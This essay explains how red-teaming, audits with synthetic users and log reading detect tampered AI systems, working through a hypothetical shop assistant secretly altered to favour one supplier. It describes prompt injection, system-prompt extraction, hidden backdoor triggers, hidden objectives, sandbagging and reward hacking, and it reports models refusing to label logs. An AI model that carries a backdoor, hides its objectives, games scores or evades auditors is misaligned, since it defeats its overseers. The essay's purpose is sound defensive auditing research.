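A red team attacks a system to learn whether anybody can make it misbehave, while an auditor with synthetic users checks whether the system still behaves as its operator approved. The auditor is already close to red-teaming, however, if a scan of the weights points to one politician and the auditor steers conversations towards him as a result.

A system can fail red-teaming and still pass an audit for breaches, or the reverse. A chatbot that explains how to build a weapon on a tester's fortieth attempt has a fault, but it may have had that fault when it was approved, so finding it doesn't show that a breach occurred. An intruder who makes an assistant recommend one product more often has changed its behavior without making it easier to attack.

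Some red teams are people who spend days arguing with a model, and others are programs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used one model to write questions that might trick another into revealing a hidden behaviour, and a classifier to pick out the attempts that worked. Red teams can also use indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in a web page or document that the system reads. The startup Gray Swan tried 15 such attacks on current models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the probability of compromise ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A buyer can use these figures to choose a model that is harder to hijack, but not to estimate how many customers have encountered a hijacked one, because attacks aren't a sample of what customers write.

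The operator's third option is to read the logs of real conversations, where there is no test for the model to recognise. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts of coding agents at work to see whether it was becoming more common for agents to exaggerate their success or weaken the checks on their own work.

| | Red-teaming | Audit with synthetic users | Reading real users' logs |
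|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Attacks aimed at a particular failure | Realistic conversations, written or replayed | Whatever customers wrote |
| Baseline | A rule about what the system must not do | A trusted copy or past answers | A rule, or logs from an earlier period |
| Timing | In bursts, often before a release | Continuous, while the system is in service | After the conversations have happened |
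| Visibility to the target | High, since attacks look like attacks | Low, if the disguise holds | None during the conversation |
| Statistical guarantee | None about failures that nobody found | A known false alarm rate, and a power that depends on the change | Estimates for real traffic, limited by the reader's errors |
| Cost | Mostly expert time | Accounts, conversations and a trusted copy | No test traffic, but a large reading bill and a loss of privacy |
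| Typical misses | Small changes that break no rule | Behaviour that its conversations never trigger | Faults that look normal in a single conversation, and altered logs |

### An assistant that favours one supplier

Take an online tool shop whose assistant handles 5,000 conversations a day. In 500 of them, a customer asks which drill or saw to buy. The shop stocks five suppliers, and the approved assistant recommends each about 20% of the time. An intruder adds a line to the system prompt, and the assistant now recommends Supplier C 60% of the time. (All these figures are invented.)

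A red team would probably begin with dangerous requests and attempts to get an undeserved refund, which the assistant would resist as well as it did before the breach. The team's best chance of detecting the breach is to get the assistant to recite its system prompt, because anyone with the approved prompt could then spot the intruder's extra line in seconds. But the assistant may refuse, especially if the intruder has told it to keep the line secret. Testers might also ask about drills, but they wouldn't see a few recommendations of a decent drill as a failure.

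The auditor sends the same product questions to the live assistant and to a trusted copy running the approved prompt, then counts how often each system names each supplier. The auditor doesn't know which of the five suppliers to suspect, so tests them all, with a 1% false alarm rate for each. Asking each system about 35 questions gives an 80% chance of detecting the change. If one in ten realistic conversations is about choosing a product, the audit needs about 350 conversations with each system. A hundred accounts could hold the live assistant's share in a day.

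Someone reading the logs has far more data. On the first day, recommendations of Supplier C jump from about 100 to about 300, which chance can't explain. But someone has to count the recommendations to notice the jump, because a model that checks the conversations one at a time for misbehaviour will find 300 polite and sensible recommendations. The jump could also have an innocent cause, such as Supplier C cutting its prices that morning. An auditor who gives the trusted copy the same price list can tell whether the prices explain the jump.

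The shop could also compare the running prompt with the approved one. This is quicker than any of the three methods, but it is reliable only if the intruder can't falsify what the server reports.

### The same change for one rare kind of customer

The extra line could instead apply only to people buying for a hospital, who account for one in 10,000 of the shop's conversations. They all ask which tool to buy, and everyone else gets the approved assistant.

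An audit that uses ordinary conversations now needs about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one hospital buyer, and about 350,000 to collect the 35 hospital buyers that the comparison requires. Comparing the wording of the answers, as the rank test does, might require fewer conversations.

Only one real hospital buyer appears in the logs every two days, so collecting 35 takes ten weeks. Someone must then think to group the recommendations by customer type.

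A red team can invent 200 kinds of customer, from school caretakers to film crews, and have each ask about drills, rather than wait for hospital buyers. The plan fails if the list leaves out hospitals. Recommending Supplier C is still not a failure in itself, so the team also needs the auditor's trusted copy for comparison. At 35 questions for each kind of customer, the test takes 7,000 conversations with each system. Checking five suppliers for each kind makes 1,000 comparisons, so a 1% false alarm rate produces about ten false alarms. A second round on the suspicious cases would clear up most of those.

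Getting the assistant to recite its prompt would work as well as before, because the extra line mentions hospitals no matter how rarely hospital buyers visit the shop.

### How reliably AI reads logs

Few operators can pay people to read 5,000 conversations a day, so AI does most of the reading. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used AI this way when investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and that METR spent roughly $400,000 on its analysis. METR warned that its AI readers were often unreliable. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

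Hall and Thompson then tested such readers on METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), which contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. Some of the agents cheat to get a high score (reward hacking), and others deliberately perform below their ability (sandbagging). At a 5% false alarm rate, the best readers caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives these figures as 98% and 71% to 81%, and reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A 5% false alarm rate would produce that ratio if about 3% of the logs contained misbehaviour.

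When misbehaviour is less common than that, false alarms take over. For a reader that catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless logs, 10,000 logs give:

| Logs with real misbehaviour | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

At the tool shop, the same reader would raise about 250 false alarms a day. A hospital buyer would use the assistant every other day, and the reader would probably see nothing wrong with the recommendation.

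Hall and Thompson conclude that AI readers can't yet be relied on to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate corrects for the reader's known errors:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the reader flags 12.5% of logs, the true share is (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 10%. The correction works less well for rare behaviour. A flagged share of 5.75% gives a true share of 1%, but if the false alarm rate is 5.5% rather than 5%, the true share is only about 0.3%. Breaches that affect few users are this rare, so Hall and Thompson's optimism about estimates doesn't apply to them.

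The same arithmetic applies to any automated scorer, including the grader in an audit with synthetic users. If the grader makes no mistakes, finding a behaviour that appears in one conversation in 100 takes about 300 conversations. If it detects 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of other conversations, an auditor who only compares the number of flags for the live system and the trusted copy needs about 11,000 conversations with each. Far fewer are needed if people read the conversations the grader flags. About 370 conversations then give a 95% chance of catching a real case, and people have to read about 21 of them.

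The 80% figure is probably optimistic for a real breach. METR produced most of its sandbagging examples by telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage its work and then having another model edit out any mention of the instruction. METR says the resulting examples are often obvious, and that a good score on them is neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks. It also found that catching sandbagging depended heavily on seeing the agent's reasoning, which outside auditors usually can't see. A model can also refuse to grade, as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 both did when asked to label the logs for Hall and Thompson.

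### Rare failures and hidden triggers

A red team needs only one successful attack to show that a model has to be fixed. If a model will help somebody poison a water supply, its developer has to fix that, even if only one customer in a hundred million would ever ask. No audit of ordinary conversations can measure a rate that low, and the developer doesn't need to know the rate to decide that the model needs fixing.

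Red-teaming is also more likely than an audit with synthetic users to find a backdoor when the attacker keeps its trigger out of ordinary traffic. IAPS describes a hypothetical coding model that writes subtly insecure code when it sees a secret phrase. Foreign agents inside the target companies then insert the phrase into those companies' files. Before the phrase is inserted, a tester could trigger the behavior only by trying inputs unlike ordinary traffic. The attacker can make the behavior even harder to trigger by requiring two conditions at once, such as American code and a particular company's name.

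The chance of success may still be small. As the Qwen loyalty showed, attacks can fail even when the attacker knows a lot. Sheshadri and colleagues ran a broader test on 56 models that each hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

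The agent succeeded more often, between 51.6% and 58.0% of the time, when a second model wrote it varied prompts for techniques like those tried on the Qwen models, such as writing the start of the audited model's reply. The same techniques without the varied prompts succeeded about 35% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the variety. Almost all the improvement was on models trained on documents about their behaviour. There was little improvement on models trained on example conversations and then given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The Qwen models' loyalty also came from example conversations.

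IAPS considers all black-box testing inadequate for finding backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues' results are slightly more encouraging, but their agent was told there was something to find, and a red team at a bank usually doesn't know that.

### Slow changes and affected customers

A patient intruder at the tool shop could raise Supplier C's share by two percentage points a week. A red team would have nothing to find, because no single answer is wrong. An auditor comparing each week with the last would need about 8,400 product questions a week for an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 20% to 22%. If the auditor instead compares the system with a trusted copy that never changes, about 115 questions to each are enough after ten weeks, when the share has reached 40%. Logs from before the first edit could also serve as a fixed baseline, but prices and customers change a good deal in ten weeks.

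The audit also gives an estimate of how many people a breach affects. In the original example, 35 product questions might produce 21 recommendations of Supplier C from the live assistant and 7 from the copy. At 500 product questions a day, that difference of 40 percentage points means about 200 customers a day steered towards Supplier C. With so few test questions, the 95% range is wide, from about 100 to 300, but the shop can still use it to decide how urgently to act and roughly how many customers to write to. The shop couldn't get this estimate from a red team's success rate, which depends on the attacks the team chose. Similarly, OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts predicted changes in real traffic less well than a replay of ordinary ones.

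Ordinary conversation also works well for finding common behaviour. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the agent reliably identified flattery and self-promotion through chat alone because the models showed both in everyday replies, even though they seldom confessed to either.

### Using the two together

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to run every red-team attack on both the live system and the trusted copy. An attack that works equally well on both reveals an old weakness, while one that works on only one of them is evidence that the live system has changed. An attack might work only on the copy because an intruder's new instructions make the live system refuse more. The attacks will stand out, so the auditor should send them from separate accounts and keep the synthetic users' accounts for ordinary conversation.

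Audits and red-teaming can inform each other. If the audit shows that only answers about drills have shifted, the red team knows where to attack. If the red team finds a suspicious answer to a hospital buyer, the auditor can add a few hospital buyers to the daily conversations, with messages worded like those of ordinary customers.

Synthetic users can also help when an intruder may have tampered with the logs. Each synthetic user keeps its own copy of its conversations, so the auditor can ask the operator for the stored versions and compare the two. Any difference means the logs have been altered.

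A red team can also test the audit itself by secretly making harmless changes to the live system and seeing which ones the auditor reports. If the red team makes 20 changes and the auditor finds 17, the detection rate for changes of that kind is probably between 62% and 97%. Without such a trial, an auditor who reports nothing for months can't tell whether the system is secure or the audit could be missing breaches.

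### Anthropic's blind auditing game

The best-known trial of this sort is a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al.) describes how one team gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, and four other teams, who knew nothing about it, tried to work out what was wrong with the model.

The objective concerned reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. The first team made up 52 biases for them, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, even where it is unsuitable. It trained Claude on invented documents that described these biases, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. Claude also exploited the other five without any reward, which suggests it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The team also trained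 it to hide this aim.

The investigators had about three days. To win, they had to both explain a strange tendency to end poems with a verse about the poem itself and name more than 90% of the biases.

| Team | Access | Time to the key discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 hours | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 hours | 31 |
| 3 | Training data and weights, though it used only black-box access to the model | 6 hours | 10 |
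| 4 | Black-box access only | Never, after more than 14 hours | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the training texts they received. Teams 1 and 2 used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can interpret. One researcher on Team 1 fed the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", and one of the features that activated led directly to the documents.

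Team 3 wasn't allowed to use that tool. It began the model's replies with a fake private note about what not to mention, sampled hundreds of completions, and noticed repeated references to reward models and to an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those words when it found the documents through an invented person's name that kept appearing.

Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Marks and colleagues believe the task was possible without the data, because the model will describe the Oxford study in detail to anyone who asks about it. But Team 4 never learned that the study existed. It saw plenty of odd behaviour but, unlike the teams with the data, couldn't rule out the simplest explanation, that somebody had trained each oddity separately.

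The game involved four teams of different sizes and only one model, so it can't show how much each kind of access helps. The training data also described the objective openly, which made the objective easier to find for anyone who could search the data. A real insider would be unlikely to leave such documents behind.

The game was also harder than a breach audit in one respect, because no team had a trusted copy of the model to compare against. The rules limited the use of other models and barred comparisons with Anthropic's real training data. On ordinary chat questions, the altered model exploited the biases far more often than the original Claude 3.5 Haiku did. An auditor who asked both models for the same hundred recipes would probably have noticed the altered model adding chocolate. That would have been enough to report a change, but Team 4 also had to explain it.

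Since every team received an altered model, the game didn't measure false alarms either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) does measure them, by giving investigators five models. Two underperform unless the prompt contains a password, and the other three are harmless, so a team that suspects all five is wrong about three.

### Proposed exercises at AI companies

IAPS wants the US government to fund regular exercises of this kind at the leading AI companies. It would split them into two parts, because few people are expert in both breaking into networks and tampering with models. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to reach the training data, the computing clusters and the development pipeline. Private firms such as Gray Swan and Trail of Bits would start with that access and try to sabotage or subvert a model, while the company's defenders tried to detect and stop them.

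The attackers would begin with every advantage, including full access and knowledge of the defences, and lose some of these advantages in each round. The first round the defenders win would show the minimum protection a company needs. IAPS would begin with one or two volunteers and add two or three more in the second year. From the third year, participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The detailed results would be secret, but the other companies would receive anonymised lessons.

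The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has a similar plan with a $250 million budget for the pilot. The plan focuses on "sleeper agents", IFP's name for models with backdoors. A new AI Security Office, under the Departments of Defense and Commerce, would hire some teams to attack the way companies select data and train models, and others to test existing defences for gaps. If the pilot went well, Congress could expand it into a programme costing several billion dollars.

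Both plans are modeled on Eligible Receiver 97, a secret American exercise in 1997. A National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to show how poorly the country had protected its military networks and infrastructure, and the findings led to what became US Cyber Command.

As they stand, neither plan would reveal much about synthetic users. IAPS would attack replicas instead of live systems, because tampering with a real training run could ruin a model worth millions of dollars. It accepts that this makes the test somewhat less realistic. A replica has no customers for a synthetic user to hide among. IFP would judge its pilot partly by an exercise scheduled in advance, and defenders who know the date will watch more closely than usual. Either plan could also include, at little expense, the harmless changes described above, made to a live service on a day the auditor doesn't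 know.

Both would also put the executive branch in charge. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), points out that officials there have strong reason to look for a model's loyalty to China or to its developer, but much less reason to look for loyalty to themselves. They also control contracts and export licences that the AI companies depend on. FAI proposes that Congress assign the testing to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or to a new body with similar independence.
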